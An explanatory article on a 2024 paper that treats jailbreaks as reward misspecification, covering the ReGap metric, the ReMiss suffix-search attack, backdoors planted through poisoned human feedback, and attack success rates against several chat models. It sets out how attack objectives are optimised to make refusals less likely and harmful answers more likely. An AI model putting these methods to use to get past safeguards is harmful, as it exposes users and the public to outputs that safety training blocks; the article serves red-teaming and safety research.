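# "Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem" and the ReGap Metric

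## Jailbreaks, alignment training and implicit rewards

*Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (2024), by Xie, Gao and colleagues, examines why chatbots with safety training still give harmful answers to some prompts. Developers commonly train these models against a reward, a score for how good an answer is. The paper claims that for some prompts, the reward behind a model's training ranks a harmful answer above a harmless one, and that a successful attack amounts to finding such a prompt. It proposes ReGap, a measure of this error, and ReMiss, an attack system that uses ReGap.

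"Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem" is by Zhihui Xie, Jiahui Gao, Lei Li, Zhenguo Li, Qi Liu and Lingpeng Kong, of the University of Hong Kong and Huawei Noah's Ark Lab. They posted the first version to the preprint server arXiv on 20 June 2024 and the fifth on 19 April 2025. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference, accepted the paper for 2025.

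### Jailbreaks and red teaming

A large language model π takes a text prompt x and writes an answer y one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible next tokens. The probability that it gives answer y to prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in y. Anyone who can see those probabilities can therefore calculate how likely the model was to give any answer, even one it never gave, and nearly everything in the paper depends on this calculation.

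A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give an answer its safety training should have prevented. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, similarly defines it as an attack by the model's user that aims to get around restrictions on the model's outputs. Well-known methods include putting the request into a cipher, translating it into a language that is rare in the training data, and splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, many leading models now resist most familiar methods, but attackers keep finding new ones. One recent initiative crowd-sourced more than 60,000 successful attacks on state-of-the-art models.

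Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Doing this by hand is slow, so researchers have automated it. In one approach that NIST describes, an attacker model writes prompts, a target model answers them and a judge model decides whether the answers are harmful. Another approach treats the attack as a search problem. The researcher picks a measure that should be low when an attack is going well, and a program repeatedly changes the prompt to lower it. The choice of measure limits how well the search can work, and it is the main concern of Xie and colleagues. They study attacks that leave the harmful request unchanged and add a string of text, called a suffix, after it.

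### Alignment training from human preferences

A model fresh from pretraining has learned to continue text from an enormous collection of documents. It has not learned to refuse anything, and it often needs careful prompting just to do a task. Alignment training is the further training that makes it helpful and teaches it to refuse harmful requests. (The word "alignment" can also mean a property, namely how far a model acts in line with human intentions. Xie and colleagues use it for the process.)

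Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers begin by training the model on good example answers. The model then writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, and people pick the better answer in each pair. A second network, the reward model, learns to give scores r(x, y) that fit these choices. The link between scores and choices is a formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

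probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that leads by 2 points wins about 88% of the time.

Last comes reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model so that it gives high-scoring answers more often. The objective has two parts:

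maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is over the training prompts and the answers the model π gives to them. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it is the average of log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over the answers π gives. It is zero when the two models behave identically and positive otherwise.

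The number β sets how strongly training penalizes the language model for moving away from the reference model. With a large β the model barely changes, and lowering β lets it change more to increase its reward. Developers want some penalty because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because without the penalty the language model may end up repeating a few high-scoring answers.

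According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this kind of training still relied mainly on human feedback in early 2026. The report also describes human raters' approval as a flawed proxy for good behaviour, since raters make mistakes and have biases. Other researchers have connected this weakness to jailbreaks. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a summary of a 2025 conference paper, Lukas cites jailbreaks as evidence that aligning models with human values remains hard.

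### Deriving the implicit reward

An outsider who wants to check whether the reward behind a model ranks answers correctly usually cannot see that reward. Companies disclose little about alignment training, which often has several phases, and some models never had a reward model at all. Xie and colleagues therefore work backwards from the finished model to a reward that would explain it. The mathematics is older than their paper. Rafailov and colleagues give a full derivation, and Lambert goes through it line by line in *Lecture 6* of a course on training from human feedback.

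Take a single prompt x. The KL term is itself an average over the model's answers, so it can go inside the same average as the reward:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Dividing by β and flipping the sign turns this into a minimisation:

minimise the average of log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − r(x, y)/β

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm too:

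minimise the average of log [π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β))]

This would be a KL divergence between π and whatever is in the denominator, if the denominator were a probability distribution. It isn't, because its values do not add up to 1 across all possible answers. The fix is to divide by their sum, which has the name "partition function":

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The quantity to minimise is now a true KL divergence minus log Z(x). Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reward and the reference model, and changing π does nothing to it. That leaves the KL divergence, whose lowest possible value is zero, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the best possible model is:

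π(y|x) = (1/Z(x)) · π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

In words, take the probability that the reference model gave to each answer, multiply it by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, and rescale so that everything adds up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives the reward in terms of the two models:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Without β, which only sets the scale, the first term is log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). This is the implicit reward, which measures how much alignment training raised the log-probability of the answer. Computing it takes one pass of each model over the answer.

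The second term is a nuisance, because Z(x) is a sum over every answer the model could possibly give. But Z(x) is the same for all answers to one prompt. Subtract the reward of one answer, y′, from the reward of another, y, and it disappears:

r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − β log [π(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x)]

Suppose a model can only refuse or comply with a harmful request, and the reference model refuses 20% of the time. If the reward is 1 for refusing and 0 for complying, and β is 0.5, the formula for the best model gives a refusal rate of about 65%. Recovering the rewards from the two models with β log (π/π_ref) gives 0.59 for refusing and −0.41 for complying. Each is below the true reward by β log Z(x), which is 0.41, so their difference is still 1, the same as between the true rewards.

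Rafailov and colleagues used this cancellation to train the language model directly on pairs of answers. They substituted the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula, which removed the need for a separate reward model and reinforcement learning. They also proved that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt to the reward changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best model. So more preference data could not reveal the missing term.

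Implicit rewards are therefore comparable only between answers to the same prompt. An answer that scores 3 on one prompt is not necessarily better than an answer that scores 1 on another. This is a bigger problem for jailbreaks than for most uses, because the attacker works by changing the prompt, which also changes Z(x). Xie and colleagues give this as their reason for using the difference in implicit reward between two answers to the same prompt.

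Another limitation is that the implicit reward measures how much a probability changed, so a model can improve a lot and still behave badly. If training raises a model's refusal rate from one in a thousand to one in ten, refusing has a high implicit reward (about 4.6) and complying has a slightly negative one, but the model still complies nine times out of ten. Lambert points out a related quirk of direct preference optimisation, where the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer can widen while the preferred answer becomes less likely.

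### Extending the idea to any fine-tuned model

The derivation so far covers models trained against a reward with a KL penalty. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) extends it to every fine-tuned model, meaning any model that has had further training after pretraining. The paper starts with a fine-tuned model and the pretrained model it came from, and defines the reward as log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. With this reward and β set to 1, the formula for the best model gives the fine-tuned model itself, regardless of how it was trained. Mitchell and colleagues computed implicit rewards for the Vicuna models, for example, which learned by imitating conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT.

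They also added the log-ratio between a small chat model and its pretrained version to the log probabilities of a much larger pretrained model. The combination was more helpful and more accurate than the small chat model. On average, it closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small chat model and a large chat model, without any fine-tuning of the large pretrained model. So the log-ratio seems to capture a good part of what fine-tuning teaches.

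Xie and colleagues adopt this reading and write that the reward is proportional to the log-ratio. This omits the Z(x) term, which doesn't affect comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Like Mitchell and colleagues, they use the pretrained model as the reference, whereas Rafailov and colleagues use the model that has already learned from example answers. With the pretrained model as the reference, the implicit reward reflects all later training, including both the imitation of examples and the stage that used human preferences.

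An implicit reward gives limited information about the reward that developers actually used, because it can be computed from any two models that give some probability to the same answers. It is the reward for which the finished model would be the perfect result of training. Real training stops early and covers only some prompts, so the finished model may differ from the best model under the real reward. If the implicit reward ranks a harmful answer above a harmless one, fine-tuning made the harmful answer more likely relative to the harmless one at that prompt. The cause could be a bad reward, or a good reward that the model failed to learn from or was never trained with on prompts of that kind.

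### Target loss and its critics

Before this paper, automated attacks that worked by search usually tried to lower the target loss. The researcher writes down one harmful answer in advance, y′, and looks for the suffix s that makes the model most likely to give it. With x‖s standing for the request followed by the suffix, the number to push down is:

−log π(y′ | x‖s)

Xie and colleagues name two attacks of this kind, GCG from 2023 and AdvPrompter from 2024. The approach is reasonable enough, since the target is often an agreeable opening such as "Sure", which NIST notes may indicate that the model is complying. The objective is also easy to compute because it requires only one fixed answer and one model.

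Xie and colleagues think the objective is flawed because an attacker wants a kind of behaviour, but the target loss measures only the probability of one particular string. A harmful request has many harmful answers, and a model may give a different one while the loss stays high. Conversely, if a suffix raises the probability of the chosen answer from one in a million to one in a thousand, the target loss falls by half, but the model may still refuse almost every time, because nothing in the objective makes refusing less likely.

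Their preliminary test on a Vicuna model is consistent with this criticism. Prompts with a high target loss generally failed as jailbreaks, so the measure is somewhat informative. But successes and failures overlapped heavily among prompts with a low target loss, where a search program most needs guidance. Other researchers had already found a different weakness, that a model has difficulty producing the intended answer when the loss on the answer's first few tokens stays high.

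The target loss also doesn't use a reference model. Some sentences are improbable under any language model because they are long or oddly worded, and the target loss doesn't separate this from the effect of safety training. ReGap does so by measuring answers against a reference model, and it also compares the harmful answer with a harmless one. However, it still scores particular strings, so Xie and colleagues' objection to target loss also applies to ReGap, though less strongly.

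## The claim that jailbreaks exploit misspecified rewards, and how ReGap measures it

Xie and colleagues start from a simple definition. Suppose people have compared two answers to a prompt x and judged y⁺ better than y⁻. The reward is misspecified at x if it ranks them the other way round:

r(x, y⁻) > r(x, y⁺)

For a harmful request, y⁺ is typically a refusal and y⁻ an answer that complies. The definition applies to one prompt at a time, so a reward can rank the two responses correctly for a plain request for burglary tips but incorrectly when twenty words are added to the end. Jailbreaking is then a search for prompts where the inequality holds.

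Other researchers use "reward misspecification" to refer to the reward that developers train with. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines it as that reward failing to rank answers in the same order as the developers' true objective would. Xie and colleagues also begin with the reward "used during the alignment process", but they then measure the implicit reward, which can differ from it.

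### How a reward could come to rank answers wrongly

Xie and colleagues give two explanations. One is poor generalisation, where the reward model gives unreliable scores on prompts unlike those in its training data. The other is bad labels, which annotators can produce by mistake or maliciously, for example to plant a backdoor (a trigger phrase that switches refusals off).

As evidence that such errors are common, *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* cites a benchmark on which reward models picked the better of two subtly different answers less than 80% of the time. On *RMGAP* (2026), which tests how well reward models generalise across diverse preferences, four reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters chose correctly in 62% to 70% of pairs, where guessing would score 50%. These results make errors on jailbreak prompts plausible, but neither figure was measured on jailbreak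 prompts.

Theory also gives reason to worry about generalisation. The conference paper that Lukas summarises shows that a reward model can have low error on its own data and still produce a model that does badly under the true reward. This happens mainly because the data shift during training, as the language model starts giving answers that the reward model hasn't learned to score. In a jailbreak, the attacker causes the shift by changing the prompt after training.

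### The case for a "primary cause"

Xie and colleagues call reward misspecification "the primary cause" of language models' vulnerability to attack. The best argument for this comes from the formula for the optimal model, which combines the reference model with the reward. A pretrained model doesn't tend to refuse, so the reward has to teach it to. If the reward scores compliance above refusal at a given prompt, training makes compliance more likely relative to refusal. Weakening the penalty for moving away from the reference model would strengthen this effect.

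The explanation also covers attacks that look very different from one another. Ciphers, translations and strings of odd words added after the request all produce prompts unlike the ones annotators saw, and a reward learned from their comparisons could be wrong on any of them. Developers can collect comparisons for only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, which would help explain why attackers keep finding new methods after the old ones are blocked. If the explanation is right, prompts with a small or negative reward gap should tend to work as jailbreaks, and this can be tested.

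Calling misspecification the "primary" cause ranks it above other causes, which this argument doesn't support. Xie and colleagues test whether misspecification and successful attacks occur together. They don't test how vulnerable a model would be if its training reward ranked every pair of answers correctly. A model could still learn the wrong rule from such a reward (goal misgeneralisation).

### The ReGap formula

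ReGap is the implicit reward of the harmless answer minus the implicit reward of the harmful one:

ReGap(x, y⁺, y⁻) = log [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − log [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)]

Xie and colleagues treat a ReGap value "close to or below 0" as a sign of misspecification. This is slightly broader than their definition, which requires the gap to be negative. A gap just above zero means the implicit reward ranks the answers correctly, but only by a small margin.

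An attacker who adds a suffix s to the request wants ReGap to be as low as possible at the new prompt, x‖s. Expanding the logarithms gives three terms to push down:

−log π(y⁻|x‖s) + log π(y⁺|x‖s) + log [π_ref(y⁻|x‖s) / π_ref(y⁺|x‖s)]

The term −log π(y⁻|x‖s) is the target loss from earlier attacks, and lowering it promotes the harmful answer. Lowering log π(y⁺|x‖s) suppresses the harmless answer, which the target loss does not do. The ratio at the end corrects for the reference model, and Xie and colleagues say it stops the search from suppressing the harmless answer too much. A log probability can fall without limit, and a gibberish suffix may make a polite refusal improbable under any language model. If the refusal becomes equally improbable under the reference model, the correction rises by as much as the suppression term falls, so the two changes cancel.

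The correction also means that a suffix can lower ReGap by making the reference model more likely to refuse, even if the aligned model behaves exactly as before. In the ReMiss attack, Xie and colleagues give the aligned model's probabilities extra weight because this worked better in practice, so ReMiss minimises a modified version of ReGap. The extra weight also makes the reference model's effect less important.

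ReGap also depends on which two answers it compares. The harmful answer comes from a dataset, and the harmless one is the aligned model's own answer to the request without a suffix, so nobody has to write or label a refusal for every request. But if the model complies even without a suffix, ReGap compares two harmful answers.

### A worked example

Take a harmful request with one refusal and one compliant answer, and let the remaining probability go to other answers. The reference model gives the refusal with probability 0.01 and the compliant answer with probability 0.20. After alignment training, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.01. (A full answer from a real model would have a far lower probability, but ReGap depends only on ratios.) With natural logarithms, the implicit rewards are:

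refusal: ln(0.60 / 0.01) = 4.094

compliance: ln(0.01 / 0.20) = −2.996

ReGap is the difference, +7.09, so training strongly favoured the refusal. If an attacker then changes the prompt so that the aligned model's probabilities become 0.02 for the refusal and 0.50 for compliance, the implicit rewards become 0.693 and 0.916, and ReGap falls to −0.22. For simplicity, this example keeps the reference model's probabilities fixed, whereas Xie and colleagues recalculate them for the altered prompt.

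So far, the sign of ReGap matches the model's behaviour. The table adds two cases where it doesn't.

| Case | Reference model: refuse / comply | Aligned model: refuse / comply | ReGap | Likelier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.01 / 0.20 | 0.60 / 0.01 | +7.09 | Refusal |
| Attack with negative ReGap | 0.01 / 0.20 | 0.02 / 0.50 | −0.22 | Compliance |
| Attack with positive ReGap | 0.01 / 0.20 | 0.05 / 0.40 | +0.92 | Compliance |
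| Reference model that already refuses | 0.50 / 0.01 | 0.60 / 0.02 | −0.51 | Refusal |

In the third case the compliant answer is eight times as likely as the refusal, yet ReGap is comfortably positive. In the last case ReGap is negative, although the refusal is thirty times as likely as the compliant answer. Rearranging the formula shows why:

ReGap = log [π(y⁺|x) / π(y⁻|x)] − log [π_ref(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)]

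The first term shows which answer the aligned model is more likely to give, and the second shows the same for the reference model. ReGap is negative when the aligned model favors the harmful answer by a larger ratio than the reference model does. In the first three cases, the reference model is 20 times as likely to comply as to refuse, so ReGap is negative only if that ratio is above 20 for the aligned model. The reference model's ratio is 25 when its probabilities of refusing and complying are 0.02 and 0.50, and 8 when they are 0.05 and 0.40.

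Xie and colleagues don't discuss such cases, which follow from their formula, but Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem in a study of preference training, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. They distinguish the ranking by implicit reward from the ranking by the model's own probabilities, and consider the second more important in practice because users get answers drawn from the model, not from its ratio to a reference model. Several well-known chat models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in fewer than 60% of pairs on common preference datasets. On one dataset, the figure for Llama 2 7B Chat, which Xie and colleagues also attack, was 40%, or 53% after adjusting for length. Chen and colleagues did not single out harmful requests, but they found that the reference model's probabilities largely determined the ranking and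 that direct preference optimisation rarely reversed it.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, describe the third case in the table exactly. They use the name "undesirable solution space" for models that improve on the reference model but still give the worse answer a higher probability. They also show that a correct reward and perfect training don't rule this out. For the best possible model,

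log [π(y⁺|x) / π(y⁻|x)] = log [π_ref(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] + (r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) / β

With the reference model from the example, the first term on the right is about −3. If β is 1 and the reward correctly scores the refusal 2 points higher, ReGap is +2, but the total is −1, so the model is still about 2.7 times as likely to comply as to refuse. A jailbreak like this can work when the reward is correctly specified but too weak to overcome what the model learned in pretraining. How much this weakens the claim that misspecification is the main cause depends on how often real jailbreaks work this way.

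ReGap also looks at only two answers, while a model can give many others. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts. This method can make preferred answers less likely even as the gap between them and the rejected answers widens. Here, much of the lost probability went to harmful answers, and the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% even though the gap on the training pairs improved. The drop came mainly from pairs of answers that the model represented in similar ways, and removing those pairs from the training data prevented it.

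### Whether a negative ReGap means the training reward was wrong

Even a clearly negative ReGap doesn't show that developers trained with a bad reward. Mitchell and colleagues showed that every fine-tuned model has an implicit reward by construction, whether or not its developers used one. Vicuna, one of the models that Xie and colleagues attack, was fine-tuned to imitate ChatGPT answers, so there was no reward model to rank answers wrongly, unless one counts whatever reward shaped the ChatGPT answers.

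The same flaw in the argument applies to models that did train against a reward. Even if that reward scores refusal above compliance for every harmful prompt, a model trained only on prompts without suffixes may learn to refuse only plain requests. ReGap may then be negative when an attacker adds a suffix. Conversely, the training reward can be wrong for a prompt that the model still refuses because of what it learned from other prompts.

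Xie and colleagues apply the word "reward" to any kind of fine-tuning, so they are in effect claiming that fine-tuning pushed the model in the wrong direction, or hardly pushed it at all, at the prompts where jailbreaks succeed. This claim can still be tested. The third case in the table would count against it, because there fine-tuning pushed the model in the right direction and the attack worked anyway.

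Researchers would need a different test to show that the reward developers used was at fault. They would have to run the original reward model on the jailbreak prompts and check whether it scores the harmful answers higher. Xie and colleagues' backdoor experiments come closest to this, because the training labels in those experiments were deliberately wrong.

### How well implicit rewards generalise

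Implicit and explicit rewards can disagree even when they are learned from the same data. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds on the same human preferences, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The explicit reward model outputs a score directly, while the implicit reward comes from a model trained with direct preference optimisation. On new examples from the training dataset, the two did about equally well, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of comparisons. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of comparisons, but the gap was fairly small, with the implicit reward's accuracy 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

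Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They proved that an implicit reward model can judge answers well without being able to produce good ones. This argues against the popular idea that such a model has a harder job because the same network has to do both. To score every correct answer higher than every incorrect one by a margin δ, a model need not raise the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ = 3 and β = 1, the factor is about 20, which would raise the probability of a correct answer from one in a billion to one in 50 million.

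They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. After training, the implicit reward ranked a correct route above an incorrect one in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly better than the explicit reward model's 98.0%. The same language model failed to generate a single correct route, even for the networks in its training data. A model can therefore rank answers almost perfectly by implicit reward and never generate a correct one, so a high ReGap score doesn't guarantee a refusal.

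Razin and colleagues found a better explanation, which is that implicit rewards depend more on how an answer is worded. An explicit reward model scores the language model's internal representation of the whole answer, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings. An implicit reward adds up the log-ratios of individual tokens, and making one token more likely takes probability away from the alternatives, which may include synonyms.

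In a small experiment, both kinds of reward model were trained to favour four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. Both were perfect on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit reward model stayed perfect, while the implicit one was right about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. Training had therefore made the implicit reward model favour disagreement on the paraphrases.

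The effect was smaller on ordinary preference data. The table gives average accuracy across six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
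| Maths | Maths with different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit rewards did worse when the wording changed, but as well or better when the subject changed. Razin and colleagues say other factors probably matter too, and leave open why implicit rewards sometimes do better.

These results are a second reason not to treat ReGap as a measure of the training reward. A negative value could come from the wording of the two answers, even if an explicit reward model trained on the same data would have ranked them correctly. Someone using ReGap could check for this by rewording the refusal and seeing whether the sign changes.

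It is less clear how much this matters for jailbreaks, because Razin and colleagues' tests changed the wording of the answers, whereas an attacker changes the prompt. They cite a proof by Im and Li that, under simplified conditions, implicit rewards can generalise well to new prompts when the answers stay the same. That may help ReGap with stock refusals, which use much the same words whatever the request. It helps less when an attacker asks for a reply in another language, because the model's answer may then share almost no words with either of the two answers that ReGap compares.

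## What the experiments found

Xie and colleagues first tested ReGap on models that other researchers had sabotaged, so they already knew that the training reward was wrong and which words would trigger harmful answers. They then used ReGap to attack ordinary chat models.

### The backdoor test

The method of sabotage comes from Rando and Tramèr's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023). A malicious annotator writes harmful requests, ends each one with a secret trigger, and labels the more harmful of two answers as better. A reward model trained on these labels tends to rank more harmful answers higher when the trigger is present, and reinforcement learning can pass this error on to the language model. Without the trigger, the model still behaves safely, which makes the backdoor hard to notice.

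Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) made five backdoored models from Llama-2-7B, each with its own trigger, for a competition they describe in *Competition Report*. They poisoned 25% of the training data to make the backdoors strong.

Xie and colleagues measured the misspecification rate of these models, the share of prompts with a ReGap below zero. For each prompt, they used the model's reply to the prompt alone as the harmless answer and its reply to the prompt plus the trigger as the harmful answer.

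| Text after the prompt | Misspecification rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 20% |
| Triggers of the other four models | About 40% |
| The model's own trigger | Nearly 99% |

ReGap clearly detects the backdoors, but the lower figures are harder to interpret. Xie and colleagues take them as a sign that the models are reasonably well aligned, yet 20% means that ReGap was negative for one ordinary prompt in five. Some of these may be false alarms, where the model would refuse anyway. The rise to 40% may partly reflect a real drop in safety. Rando and colleagues scored the five models' answers with an unpoisoned reward model, which gives safer answers higher scores. The average was about 2.5 for plain prompts, 0.8 with random strings at the end and −7.3 with the true triggers, so even random strings made the answers somewhat less safe.

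The 99% figure is largely due to how Xie and colleagues chose the harmful answers. They sampled each answer from the model with the trigger in place, then calculated how likely the model was to give that same answer under the same condition. A model usually assigns a fairly high probability to its own output. This made a negative ReGap value likely but not certain, since ReGap also depends on the reference model. Someone auditing a model for an unknown trigger couldn't repeat the test, because producing the harmful answers requires the trigger.

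The competition itself was harder because teams had to find the triggers. The two best teams compared the five models' internal representations of each token, expecting poisoning to have changed those of the trigger's tokens the most. The third-placed team searched for text that made harmful answers more likely, which is close to minimising the target loss. Xie and colleagues do not report testing a search guided by ReGap, though it would have been a natural entry.

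A second limit is that the experiment created the misspecification by poisoning the labels. It shows that ReGap responds to a wrong reward where one exists, but not whether ordinary jailbreaks have the same cause. Xie and colleagues connect the two by analogy, describing jailbreaks as "naturally-occurring backdoors", which assumes much of what they need to show.

Rando and Tramèr also found that a misspecified reward isn't always enough to make a model vulnerable. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons cut the reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 75% to 44%, so it scored the harmful answer higher more often than not. But they generally had to poison about 5% for the backdoor to reliably survive reinforcement learning and appear in the language model.

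### ReMiss against earlier attacks

ReMiss trains a language model to add readable text to harmful requests in order to lower a weighted form of ReGap. AdvPrompter (Paulus, Zharmagambetov et al., 2024) uses the same optimisation framework but lowers the target loss instead, so comparing them mainly tests the effect of the objective.

The requests come from AdvBench, a dataset of 520 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer. Xie and colleagues kept 104 of the instructions for testing. Their main measure is ASR@k, the share of requests for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. By default, an attempt counts as a success if the answer contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals, such as "Sorry".

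The table shows the percentage success rates on the test requests, first with ten attempts and then with one. AutoDAN and GCG are older attacks that use a single suffix for every request.

| Target model | ReMiss | AdvPrompter | AutoDAN | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 94.2 / 48.1 | 67.5 / 19.5 | 78.4 / 23.1 | 81.2 / 29.4 |
| Vicuna-7B | 98.1 / 49.0 | 87.5 / 33.4 | 84.9 / 63.2 | 82.7 / 36.7 |
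| Mistral-7B | 100.0 / 88.5 | 96.1 / 54.3 | 86.5 / 51.9 | 99.0 / 46.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.4 / 17.3 | 27.9 / 7.7 | – | – |
| Llama-2-7B | 10.6 / 4.8 | 7.7 / 1.0 | 2.1 / 1.0 | 2.1 / 1.0 |

ReMiss beat AdvPrompter on all five models, and the gap on Vicuna-13B is too large to explain by chance in the choice of requests. ReMiss did worse than another attack only on Vicuna-7B with one attempt, where it succeeded on 49.0% of requests and AutoDAN on 63.2%. Mistral-7B was so easy to attack with ten attempts that we can learn little from that comparison, but the gap with one attempt is wide.

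The Llama-2 result is much weaker. ReMiss's rate of 10.6% is about 11 requests, against about 8 for AdvPrompter, and a difference of three requests could easily be luck. On the training requests, AdvPrompter had the higher rate, 17.6% against 14.7% for ReMiss.

Paulus and colleagues also report results for a version of AdvPrompter that was first trained on attacks aimed at Vicuna-13B. It succeeded on 46.1% of the test requests for Llama-2 within ten attempts, more than four times ReMiss's rate. On Vicuna-13B it reached 74.7%, still well below ReMiss. Xie and colleagues leave this version out of their comparison, which makes sense for testing the objective, since ReMiss had no such initial training. But the omission weakens their claim that ReMiss's success rates are state of the art, at least for Llama-2, where a better starting point helped far more than a better objective.

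The ReMiss figures come from a single training run, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. The figures for AdvPrompter, the baseline, are averages over three runs that Xie and colleagues copied from the original AdvPrompter paper. When they trained AdvPrompter themselves, its ten-attempt rate was 74.0% on Vicuna-7B instead of the published 87.5%, and 3.8% on Llama-2 instead of 7.7%. Using the published figures therefore favored AdvPrompter. Still, the 13.5-point shortfall on Vicuna-7B is larger than ReMiss's lead over the published figure there, so modest gaps in the table are weak evidence of a real difference.

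Success rates also don't show whether a filter could catch the attack. A simple filter can block prompts with high perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. GCG's suffixes are gibberish, with perplexities above 90,000, while ReMiss's averaged between 17 and 71 depending on the target. AdvPrompter's were lower still on the Vicuna models and Mistral-7B, but ReMiss succeeded more often when Xie and colleagues compared the two at equal perplexity.

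Some of the successful additions asked for the answer in another language, and some presented the request as the continuation of an earlier text. Other researchers had already identified both as ways to attack models. ReMiss found them by lowering a single quantity, which gives some support to the idea that one explanation covers attacks that look very different. The support would be stronger if AdvPrompter, which has a different objective, had failed to find them, but Xie and colleagues don't report that comparison.

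### Transfer to other models and requests

An attacker usually can't see the probabilities inside a commercial model, so Xie and colleagues took ReMiss, which they had trained against Vicuna-7B, and tried its suffixes on OpenAI's models. On GPT-3.5, ReMiss succeeded on every request within ten attempts. On GPT-4, it succeeded with one attempt on 22.1% of requests (roughly 23), compared with 3.1% (roughly 3) for AdvPrompter.

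This is some of the best evidence for ReGap as an objective, because neither system had access to GPT-4 during training. It is weaker evidence about why the jailbreaks worked on GPT-4. Xie and colleagues could not compute ReGap for GPT-4, so they could not check whether its implicit reward ranked the answers wrongly on the successful prompts.

They also tested both systems on HarmBench, a separate set of 320 harmful requests. Within ten attempts, ReMiss succeeded on 93.4% of the requests against Vicuna-13B, compared with 69.7% for AdvPrompter. Against Llama-2, the rates were 37.2% and 31.5%. Both attacks succeeded several times more often against Llama-2 on HarmBench than on AdvBench, so the model probably refuses many of the HarmBench requests less firmly to begin with.

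Simple defences reduced the success rates. With an older system prompt that tells Llama-2 to put safety first, ReMiss's ten-attempt rate on AdvBench fell from 10.6% to 5.8% (6 requests). Screening incoming prompts with LlamaGuard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, made attacks much harder, though ReMiss still succeeded more often than AdvPrompter.

All the target models date from 2023 and 2024, and the best current models appear much harder to jailbreak. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, lists the chance that a single attack succeeds as 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026. Those tests use requests for help with chemical weapons and different attacks, so the rates are not directly comparable with the ones above.

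Models also differ in how well they resist jailbreaks. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Breaking the safeguards of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 per model, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as long on one model as on another from six months earlier.

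### What the reference model contributes

Xie and colleagues tested whether ReGap's correction for the reference model matters by removing it. They attacked Llama-2 with an objective that only raised the probability of the harmful answer and lowered that of the harmless one. The success rate fell to zero, even with ten attempts.

Xie and colleagues attribute this to the search suppressing the refusal too much, which the correction is meant to prevent. AdvPrompter, which ignores the refusal, still succeeded a few times on Llama-2, so suppressing the refusal without a correction seems worse than not suppressing it at all. However, the evidence is thin, because the full system succeeded on only about 11 requests and they report this test for no other model.

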